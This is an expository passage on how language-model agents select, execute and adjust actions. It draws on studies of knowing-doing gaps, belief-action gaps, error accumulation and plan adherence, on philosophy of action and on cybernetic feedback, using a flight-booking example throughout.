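Thousands of different texts can amount to the same choice. Random selection can also happen outside the model. In one variant, Schmied and colleagues had the harness replace the model's action with a randomly drawn one at 10 per cent of steps.

Some systems choose an action without writing out any reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested what developers call System One models, which score a supplied list of actions in a single pass. These models are fast and cheap to run, but when they pick the wrong action, there is no written reasoning to examine.

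### Correct reasoning and a different action

When an agent writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether it does what the reasoning recommends. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, points out that this is hard to measure where there is no reference for correct behaviour, and uses a poker simulator. Other researchers have also used small artificial tasks, where they can calculate the right action exactly.

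Schmied and colleagues used a task called a multi-armed bandit. The player faces a row of coloured buttons, each of which pays a random amount around an unknown average. Pressing the best button so far exploits what the player knows, while pressing others explores. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), balances the two by adding a bonus to the average of each button that shrinks the more often the player presses it. In the version that Schmied and colleagues illustrate, the score of a button is

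mean payment so far + √(1 / number of presses)

In one example, a player has five buttons and has pressed three of them once each. Green gave a reward of 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91, so their upper confidence bound (UCB) scores are 2.41, 1.45 and −0.91. UCB still selects yellow, which the player has not pressed, because it tries every button before comparing scores. A greedy player would press green, which has given the highest reward so far.

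The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it ranked highest was the one that UCB ranked highest, and reported that 87 per cent of its reasoning was correct. Yet the model took the greedy action in 58 per cent of steps and the optimal one in about 21 per cent. Those two figures appear to be shares of all steps. Among the steps with correct reasoning, the model was greedy about 64 per cent of the time and optimal about 24 per cent. (The paper's detailed breakdown also implies that closer to 90 per cent of the reasoning was correct.)

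Under the paper's definitions, a greedy action can differ from the optimal one only while some button remains untried. The experiment therefore found a specific fault, which is that the model tended not to press untried buttons even when its own working showed that it should. In support of this reading, Gemma2 27B almost matched UCB when the researchers made it try every button at the start, so it could choose well among options whose results it had seen.

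The smallest model in the study, Gemma2 2B, tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when its reward was low. In a test with varying numbers of repetitions, 96 per cent of its actions followed this pattern, compared with 14 per cent for the 27B model. Further training with rewards reduced the tendency and made the 2B model explore more, though still less than it should have. Schmied and colleagues studied only small and medium-sized models, all now well behind the frontier. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they found similar biases in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

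The researchers call the mismatch a "knowing-doing gap", a term that covers two different failures. Earlier work used it for models that could state facts about a task, or predict the consequences of their behaviour, but did not use that knowledge to act, which is a fault in selection. In the bandit test, the model also failed to carry out the UCB algorithm, although it had instructions to follow it and had already worked out what it required. This could be classed as faulty execution of a procedure the model had stated.

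A greedy choice can be sensible even when UCB would explore. Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Greedy Wins* that agents trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploiting more. In Schmied and colleagues' games with 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models also lost less than UCB over 50 steps, because a game that short leaves little time to benefit from exploring.

### The belief-action gap

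Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch without relying on what the model writes. Their measure splits the loss from a poor action into two parts.

Suppose the program books Flight B, and that delays to the two flights are independent. With perfect knowledge of the day's delays, it would take Flight B whenever that flight was going to be on time, Flight A when only Flight A was, and the cheaper ticket if both were going to be late. The expected value of choosing this way is

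0.70 × 420 + 0.285 × 300 + 0.015 × (−180) = 376.80 euros

Flight B has an expected value of 240 euros, so booking it yields 136.80 euros less on average than choosing with perfect knowledge. The program could avoid 30 euros of this loss by acting on its own estimates, which favour Flight A. The other 106.80 euros comes from not knowing which flights will be late.

The general formulas have the same structure. Let E be an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by its belief, and let g be the value it places on a state. If the agent takes action a, then

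R = max_b E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max_b g(T(s, b))] − max_b E[g(T(s, b))]

The agent's expected regret is the sum of two parts, Δ = R + I. R is the belief-action gap, the loss relative to the best single action given the agent's belief. I is the value of perfect information about the state.

To apply this to a language model, the researchers used a 9 × 9 grid in which the agent must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model, gpt-oss-20b, saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and then moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 games. The researchers estimated its beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to use the network's internal activity to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They inferred its values from its moves, assuming that it followed a Boltzmann rule.

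The researchers compared the move the model made when forced to choose before reasoning with the move it made after reasoning. The table gives averages for all decisions and for 762 decisions in states they kept out of the probes' training. Entropy measures how spread out the estimated belief is.

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Held-out states, before | Held-out states, after |
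|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After the model reasoned, its moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve consistency simply by making the model's beliefs about the grid more precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

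The estimates behind these figures are rough. On held-out states, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The model may have lost track of its position, or the information may simply have been harder to extract from the last three tokens of its reasoning, which the probes used. The inferred values were also weak predictors of the model's moves, with 29.2 per cent accuracy before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, against 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the fall in R may reflect a better fit. They acknowledge that a probe shows only what information can be extracted from a network and gives no direct access to its beliefs.

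In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues traced how the choice formed by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 of the decisions and making it pick a move immediately. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling. In the median case it settled 49 per cent of the way through, so much of the reasoning came after the model had a stable answer. Where the model explicitly stated its choice, its preference had almost always settled beforehand, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

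New information about the grid rarely explained the changes of preference. The researchers asked the model six factual questions about its current state before and after 682 such changes, and the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 cases. But the reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its confidence had been below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if its confidence had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in fewer than one case in ten. Editing the network's internal activity had much less effect. These results come from one model on one small grid.

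### Right facts, wrong action

Li and colleagues asked the systems questions instead of probing the network. They presented a system with a situation, such as a half-finished household task or a conversation with an airline customer, and asked for the next action. Separately, they asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was carrying, and what the policy allowed. They did this for 19,663 situations with seventeen fast systems, and with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for comparison.

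For the six most accurate systems, between 73 and 85 per cent of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The share tended to be higher for the more accurate systems, and was highest for GPT-6.1. Good systems answer every question correctly in most situations, so most of their errors are bound to occur there. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94 per cent of situations. Misreading the situation still made it nearly three times as likely to choose wrongly. It chose wrongly 30 per cent of the time when it had got at least one fact wrong, compared with 10.5 per cent when it had got them all right.

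When the researchers calculated the consequences exactly, many of GPT-6.1's "wrong" actions after correct answers were as good as the official ones. The share ranged from 34 per cent in one simulated environment to 96 per cent in another. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer when the answer key called for an action, usually one that the customer had just confirmed. The test marked this as wrong, but a company might prefer the extra caution, so the mismatch reflects a difference in values rather than a factual error.

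Wrong choices are hard to blame on the selection step, because the factual questions may have missed the fact that mattered. To rule this out, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the answers to their questions fully determined the right action. Each situation came with an ordered list of four rules, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition held. A commercial system called JEV answered nearly all the questions about those conditions correctly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, but 79 per cent of the time when given the full history of events, from which it could evidently extract the same facts.

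In about half of its mistakes, JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In most of the others, it reacted to a true but irrelevant fact. Its accuracy rose to 97 per cent when the researchers included its earlier answers in the request, and to 99.6 per cent when ordinary code applied the rules to those answers. JEV's weakness was gathering scattered facts and applying an ordered rule in a single pass. Gemma-4-31B made almost no such errors, and most of GPT-6.1's remaining mistakes came from misreading the facts.

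Giving systems the correct answers to the factual questions helped much less in the original situations, improving most of them by 3 to 7 percentage points. On 644 of the household tasks, giving JEV everything a planner would need to know about the situation added about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as "fetch the object" or "go to the appliance", added 16. JEV identified that sub-goal on its own only two-thirds of the time. It had the information about where things were and what it was holding, but often failed to choose the right next step.

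## Execution: carrying out the chosen steps

Execution covers what happens between choosing Flight A and the ticket being issued, and much of it takes place in ordinary software outside the model. The choice alone changes nothing outside the travel program, so the airline still has no reservation and the user still has the 300 euros.

### From model output to a changed environment

Suppose the program has filled in the booking form and the model now chooses to pay. The payment passes through six links, and each can fail separately:

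1. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the flight, the passenger and the price. It may have chosen the right flight and still write the wrong date.
2. The harness reads the text and extracts the call. If a bracket is missing, it may find no call at all.
3. The harness checks the call against the user's permissions and runs the tool. The fare may exceed the user's spending limit, or the model may have named a tool that does not exist.
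4. The tool sends a request to the airline's website. The connection may drop, or the website may have changed since a programmer wrote the tool.
5. The airline's system records the reservation and a payment service takes the money. The last seat may have gone, or the bank may refuse the card.
6. A reply comes back to the harness, which adds it to the model's input. If the reply gets lost, the model has no way of knowing whether the user has a ticket.

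A lost reply can do more damage than a refusal. If a ticket payment goes through but the reply is lost, a harness that automatically repeats failed steps may buy a second ticket. Programmers can guard against this by giving both requests the same identifier, so the payment service recognises and ignores the repeat.

Execution failures are easy to mistake for bad reasoning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total and accepted an answer only if it was a whole number between two markers. Roughly one answer in ten broke the format. The small model Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it wrote its working between the markers, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The arithmetic is right, but the instructions forbade working, and software that expects a single number rejects the answer.

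The first three links are inside the system if the harness counts as part of it, while the airline's records and the bank are part of the environment. If the bank refuses a valid card, execution fails even though the system made no mistake. A test that checks only for a reservation would give that run the same score as one in which the model mistyped the card number.

### When output is itself an action

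Some outputs change the environment more directly than others. If the program only displays "Take Flight A", the user can ignore the advice at no cost.

When the program emails a hotel to ask it to hold a room, its part ends once it sends the email, which it cannot take back. A receptionist still decides how to respond. An email that accepts the hotel's written offer, however, may be enough to create a booking by itself. If the program buys a plane ticket, the airline's software applies fixed rules, so no person reviews the purchase before the money moves, and the fare's refund terms determine whether the user can get it back.

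When a model writes "Book Flight A", the effect depends on whether the harness shows those words to the user, emails them to a travel agent or passes them to a payment tool.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to count actions like these. An entry on action in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who moves her head, which may also be a way of indicating agreement or shaking an insect off her ear. Some philosophers hold that the consequences of a movement belong to further actions that the movement generates, while others hold that there is a single action with many descriptions. Likewise, when the travel program submits a form, buys a ticket and spends 300 euros, it performs either several actions or one action that can be described in all three ways.

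A tester can evaluate execution without settling this question, but has to say which description the task uses. The program succeeds at the fourth link if the task is "submit the form", but only at the fifth if the task is "get the user a ticket". According to the encyclopedia, Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. For example, a program that buys a ticket for the wrong day submits the form intentionally but buys that day's ticket by mistake.

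### Why the link between choice and result matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "agency" usually means the performance of intentional actions, so it matters how a result came about as well as whether it did. In Donald Davidson's example of what philosophers call deviant causation, a climber wants to be rid of his companion, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip on the rope, but he never carries out a choice.

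Software can go wrong in the same way. In Schmied and colleagues' button-pressing experiments, the harness carried out a random action whenever it could not find one in the model's text. Suppose the model chooses the green button out of five but names it in a form the harness cannot read. The harness will still press green one time in five. In those cases, the model's output leads to the press it chose, but the choice has no influence on the colour.

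The two main kinds of deviance need different solutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. In consequential deviance, the agent brings about the intended end, but not in the way it planned. Suppose the travel program's booking fails, but a clerk at the airline's sales desk notices the abandoned form, phones the user and sells her Flight A. The usual solution is to compare what happened with the agent's plan. Here they don't match, because the plan did not include a sale by a clerk.

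Basic deviance is harder to resolve because the fault occurs earlier, between the agent's state of mind and its own movement, as in the climber's case. It has no standard solution. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop proposed that such cases lack sensitivity, meaning that a different state of mind would not have produced a correspondingly different action. For example, the climber's nervousness would not have made him lower his companion gently if he had wanted to do that instead.

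Testers can check sensitivity by changing the choice, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the result changes. With the unreadable button, the draw would be just as random if the model had chosen red, so the result isn't sensitive to the choice. But this test isn't enough on its own. In the example of the helpful clerk, the clerk would have sold Flight B if the program had tried to book it, so the result is sensitive to the program's choice even though the clerk did the work. Testers also need to compare how the result came about with the plan.

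Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories from such cases and start from the idea that control identifies agency. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber has no such control over his fingers. On this account, execution involves some responsiveness, since a system that could not notice or stop a wrong payment would not control it.

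Accidental successes are also a practical problem. Any test that looks only at the outcome counts them as successes, but they stop when the circumstances that produced them change, for instance when someone changes the default setting that happened to produce the right flight.

### How errors accumulate

A task with many steps gives execution many chances to go wrong. Let p be the probability that a system performs one step correctly. If every step has the same p, errors at different steps are independent, and the system never repairs an error, then the probability of completing t steps without a mistake is

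p × p × … × p = pᵗ

A twelve-step booking at 99 per cent accuracy per step succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. To find the length that a system completes half the time, set pᵗ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with another success rate gives the length for a stricter standard.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 95 per cent of the time |
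|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 99 per cent | 69 | 5.1 |
| 99.9 per cent | 693 | 51 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length a system completes half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times greater. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk and, on one slide, called models that write one token after another "doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula supports optimism. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the length from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. Progress can therefore look slow on single-step tests while the length of task a system can finish grows exponentially.

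None of the assumptions holds exactly for real agents. Accuracy varies from step to step, since typing a name is easier than finding the right button on an unfamiliar page. Errors also cluster. Suppose the program makes no errors on half of all websites and errs in 2 per cent of steps on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent, but it completes 69 steps about 62 per cent of the time instead of half, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

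Many errors do no lasting harm, and an agent that reads the results of its actions can repair others. If it repaired half of its errors before they mattered, a 1 per cent error rate would have the effect of a 0.5 per cent rate. A better plan may also need fewer steps. A figure such as "99 per cent per step" means little unless it is clear whether a step is a keystroke or a completed form.

### Testing execution alone

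In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models failed once puzzles grew long enough, and questioned whether the models were really reasoning. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before failing, so the models must have known the plan. They suspected faulty execution and designed a test that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs.

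The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers name a word, and the model must look up its value, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The researchers supply both the plan (the word) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to look up and add.

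In the main version, models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been below about 95.5 per cent on every turn, including the first. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on, and turn-by-turn measurements showed the same decline.

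The models could either look up values or add numbers almost perfectly over long runs. They became less accurate when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the researchers supplied, and much less accurate when they also had to look up the values. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they were no more accurate on the first turn. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model helped only slightly.

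Sinha and colleagues use "execution" to mean carrying out the steps in a plan, whether or not those steps change the environment. Their example is a flight-booking agent that checks timings, baggage allowances and reviews before it selects a flight. Someone watching the airline's website would still consider all of that checking to be decision-making. Similarly, the running total in the experiment changes nothing outside the model except the text that the researchers read. The experiment tests the ability to follow a procedure reliably, which a system needs both to work out a choice and to act on it. The model that calculated UCB's scores and then pressed a different button may have lacked the same ability.

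### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model could still score perfectly with errors in its history.

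Both causes mattered. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost eliminated this effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the largest models tested without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of mistakes is another mistake.

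Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have led them to favor correct answers over likely ones. They also did not see their earlier reasoning or refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and neither did telling models to check their previous total. Checking used up the context window, and models sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the process.

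Hiding all but the most recent turns did help. This works for a running total because only the latest total matters, but a travel program that no longer had access to the start of its conversation might lose the user's spending limit.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When given many words at once, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six values without writing out their working. With reasoning, and with accuracy of at least 80 per cent, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Sinha and colleagues expected that training on the task could change the results.

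Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a mistake may be facing the same misleading page each time rather than copying its earlier error, and only the experiment with rewritten histories can distinguish these causes.

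### Whether agents keep to their plans

Sinha and colleagues wrote the plan themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied agents that write their own. Each agent first declared one of four planning modes:

- In predefined planning, the agent writes a complete plan and follows it without revision.
- In sequential planning, it takes one step at a time and may revise the remaining steps after seeing each result.
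- In hierarchical planning, it divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- In search, it writes several competing plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the most promising run.

The researchers then gave the plan to a standard loop called ReAct, in which a model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The plan was part of the model's input, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A rule-based program checked whether the declared steps appeared in order. It allowed extra actions in between, so an agent that planned to fetch a mug from "the countertop" could visit two countertops and still pass.

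The researchers ran three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the plan's structure.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
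| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent. That range excludes the results from WebArena, where agents kept their plans more often, and Gemma's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench.

Agents departed from long plans far more often than from short ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps, but only about 5 per cent of those with six or seven. If the chance of departing had been the same at every step, it would have kept to roughly a third of the longer plans. However, longer plans may go with harder tasks, and the ReAct loop had particular difficulty preserving hierarchical plans, which were usually the longest.

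These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed 71 per cent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The checking program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

An agent can also depart from its plan and still succeed. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks but kept to its plan in about 27 per cent of runs, so it must have succeeded without keeping to the plan in at least about a fifth of runs. Sometimes the plan gave the wrong location for an object, and departing from it was sensible.

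### What a matching executor adds

Oota and colleagues also built an executor for each mode, software that imposes the mode's structure on the run. On ALFWorld, these executors nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4's success rate, from 0.48 to 0.92. The gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. The researchers attribute the largest gains to plan execution.

The ALFWorld figure of 0.92, however, comes from using the search executor on every task, regardless of the mode the model declared. Search was the best of the four modes for DeepSeek-V4 on these tasks, but the researchers knew this only after running all four. When the executor followed the model's declared mode, the success rate was 0.72. The model's declarations also matched individual tasks no better than randomly assigning the same modes in the same proportions. Nearly half of the gain from 0.48 to 0.92 therefore depended on the researchers,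 rather than the model, choosing the mode.

Search also makes several attempts at each task. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 carried out an average of 3.3 plans per task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. A travel program could do this only on a simulated website, because on a real one each attempt could buy another ticket. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers ran an ordinary ReAct agent three times without a plan and had the same judge pick a run. Success rose from 0.44 to 0.53, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 0.60. Repetition therefore explains part of the gain, but search still did far better. The comparison did not include a ReAct agent given three different plans to try, which would be a useful test.

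The predefined executor comes closest to isolating execution, because it makes one attempt and never revises its plan. The effect of following a fixed plan more strictly varied by model and benchmark. Compared with ReAct given a plan, the executor raised success on ALFWorld from 0.15 to 0.52 for Gemma, from 0.48 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V4 and by a single point for Qwen3.6. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success from 0.47 to 0.37. The comparison is imperfect because the executor wrote new plans instead of reusing those given to ReAct.

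The hierarchical executor was the best of the four on SWE-bench, yet with DeepSeek-V4 it completed only about 2 of the 14 steps it planned for a typical task. It solved 44 per cent of tasks but finished the whole plan in only 0.5 per cent, so its advantage can hardly have come from finishing plans. Dividing the problem into parts may have helped the model choose where to work, and the executor also made more calls to the model than the ReAct loop did. The rise from 0.48 to 0.92 is good evidence that the software around a model matters a great deal, but it reflects the combined effect of better execution, extra attempts, a better choice of mode and selection among finished runs.

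The same problem affects the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The 2026 edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, scores whole tasks, which require an agent to choose an approach, carry it out and recover from mistakes. A model's horizon could double because it makes half as many errors, corrects half of its errors, or finds a route with half as many steps.

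## Responsiveness: adjusting to feedback

An agent can correct its mistakes only if feedback about them changes what it does next. A system that uses feedback this way, such as the travel program, acts in a closed loop. An open-loop system, such as the booking script, acts without using feedback.

### Purpose and feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used feedback to explain how a machine could have a purpose. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay became central to cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems and flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

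"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition that the object reaches in relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition. The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that the difference between its present state and its goal controls what it does. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input signal instead of correcting errors.

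"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not entirely consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, yet it classifies some purposeful behaviour as having none. Its example is a snake striking at a frog, which happens too fast for any signal from the frog to redirect the strike. The two claims are compatible if seeing the frog before striking counts as feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback controls.

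Rosenblueth and colleagues also write of signals from the goal, which is awkward when the goal does not exist. A traveller may spend an evening looking for a direct flight that no airline operates. Her search has a purpose, but there is no flight to send her signals. One could say instead that she compares her situation with a result she has in mind. That explanation requires a representation of the goal inside the system, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour without describing internal processes.

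### A thermostat in numbers

The error signal is the difference between the target and the measurement. Suppose a thermostat controls a unit that can heat or cool a room. The target is 20°C and the room is at 16°C, so the error is 4 degrees. Every ten minutes the thermostat changes the temperature by a fixed fraction of the error, called the gain, g:

next temperature = current temperature + g × (20 − current temperature)

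With a gain of 0.5, the thermostat adds 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A timer that delivered the same amounts of heat on a schedule would work just as well until someone opened a window and the room began to lose 1 degree every ten minutes.

| Minutes | Window closed, either device | Window open, timer | Window open, thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 10 | 18.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 |
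| 20 | 19.00 | 17.00 | 17.50 |
| 30 | 19.50 | 16.50 | 17.75 |
| 40 | 19.75 | 15.75 | 17.88 |

The lower reading makes the thermostat add more heat, even without information about the window. But the temperature settles at 18°C, 2 degrees below the target, because the thermostat then adds half of that error, 1 degree, which is exactly what the window removes. Engineers often close such a gap by adding a term that grows as past errors accumulate.

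Correcting an error too strongly can make the next error larger. In a room at 16 degrees with a target of 20, let each correction be the error multiplied by a gain. With a gain of 1.5, the temperature goes to 22, 19 and then 20.5 degrees, overshooting but settling toward the target. With a gain of 2.5, it goes to 26, 11 and then 33.5, moving further from the target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same fault in a machine that chases a moving light. They compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients' hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

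Prediction can help when the target moves. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, so it has to estimate the mouse's path as well as its current position.

### When the fare rises

Suppose the fare for Flight A reaches 350 euros at checkout. The flight's expected value is then 0.95 × 600 − 350 = 220 euros, so a responsive program switches to Flight B, and its expected value is 20 euros higher than the fixed script's.

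The program should not switch flights every time Flight A's fare rises, because Flight A remains the better choice until its fare passes 330 euros. The program should also check Flight B again before switching, because if its fare has gone up by 25 euros, Flight B is worth only 215. A program can use feedback well and still book the flight it first chose, so the number of times a system changes course is a poor measure of its responsiveness.

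The program can fail at the checkout in three ways. It can fail to detect the change because it never reads the new price. It can record the new price but fail to revise its choice, and book Flight A anyway. Or it can make the wrong revision, such as switching to Flight B when the fare rises only to 320 euros. All three failures can lead it to book the wrong ticket, but better monitoring would fix only the first.

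### Three time scales

Feedback can correct an action while it is under way, change the next step, or change how a system behaves in later tasks.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Problem of Action* (1978) concerns the fastest kind of adjustment to feedback. Frankfurt calls a movement purposive when it is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference. Carter explains, in a discussion of Frankfurt, that a movement can be purposive without being an action. A person's pupils widen purposively as the light fades, but the person does not guide them. In an action, the agent guides the movement, as a driver coasting downhill does in Frankfurt's example by being ready to intervene.

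Frankfurt finds the contrast between acting and merely being moved in spiders as well as people, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*. His account therefore does not require an agent to have human thoughts. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes the account, arguing that the theories philosophers have since built on it are problematic.

A language-model agent has little feedback with which to adjust a tool call in progress. When it fills in a web form, the model receives nothing from the page while it is writing the call, and it can't change the call once the harness submits the form. Ordinary code makes most of the corrections during the call, such as waiting for a slow page or restoring a lost connection. The model can correct its own text as it writes, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. It may begin to recommend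 Flight B, write out the sum again and recommend Flight A before it has called any tool.

A model adjusts between steps based on its context, which grows with each observation while the model's weights (its parameters) stay the same. But earlier errors in the context can lead to new ones, as they did in the self-conditioning experiments.

An agent can use a lesson from one task in later tasks only if the lesson is stored outside the original task. The harness may save a note that a certain airline raises its fares at checkout, which the agent can read when it makes the next booking. Alternatively, developers may retrain the model on many past runs, which changes its weights and so affects its behaviour even without the note.

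Chai and Railton regard every action as partly an experiment, because its outcome can show that the agent's model of the world is wrong. A simple rule for learning from such outcomes has the same form as the thermostat's:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose the program estimates a 0.95 probability that Flight A will be on time, and the flight arrives late. The outcome counts as 0. If α is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.855, and Flight A at its original fare of 300 euros is now worth 213 euros, less than Flight B, so one late arrival is enough to reverse the program's preference. If α is 0.01, the estimate falls only to 0.9405 and Flight A is still worth about 264 euros. The smaller α keeps the estimate steadier, but the program will need many trips to detect that an airline has become unreliable.

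In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that all agents, from lizards to people, are organised as feedback control systems. Each has a goal, perceives its situation, compares the two and acts to reduce the difference. Evolution added further loops that supervise this one. Tomasello uses living lizards as a model for the earliest vertebrate agents, which could pursue a goal and hold back when conditions were wrong. Early mammals, which he models on squirrels, could also imagine several actions and their likely results before choosing, and monitor their progress. Great apes can also reflect on how they are deciding and revise a decision when new evidence conflicts with it. Humans regulate one another's actions too, both as partners and in groups.

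This sequence does not match the three time scales exactly, because Tomasello's levels differ in what a loop monitors as well as in how fast it works. A lizard, for example, also learns from experience. But the sequence does explain why an animal can adjust on one time scale and not on another, since it may adjust its movements very well and still be unable to examine its plan. The history is inferred from living species, whose behaviour may differ from that of their ancestors.

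### Feedback and reasons

Using feedback is different from responding to reasons. A thermostat uses feedback constantly without recognising anything as a reason. Conversely, if a user says at the outset that she cannot arrive late because she is giving the opening speech, that is a reason to choose Flight A but not feedback on anything the program has done.

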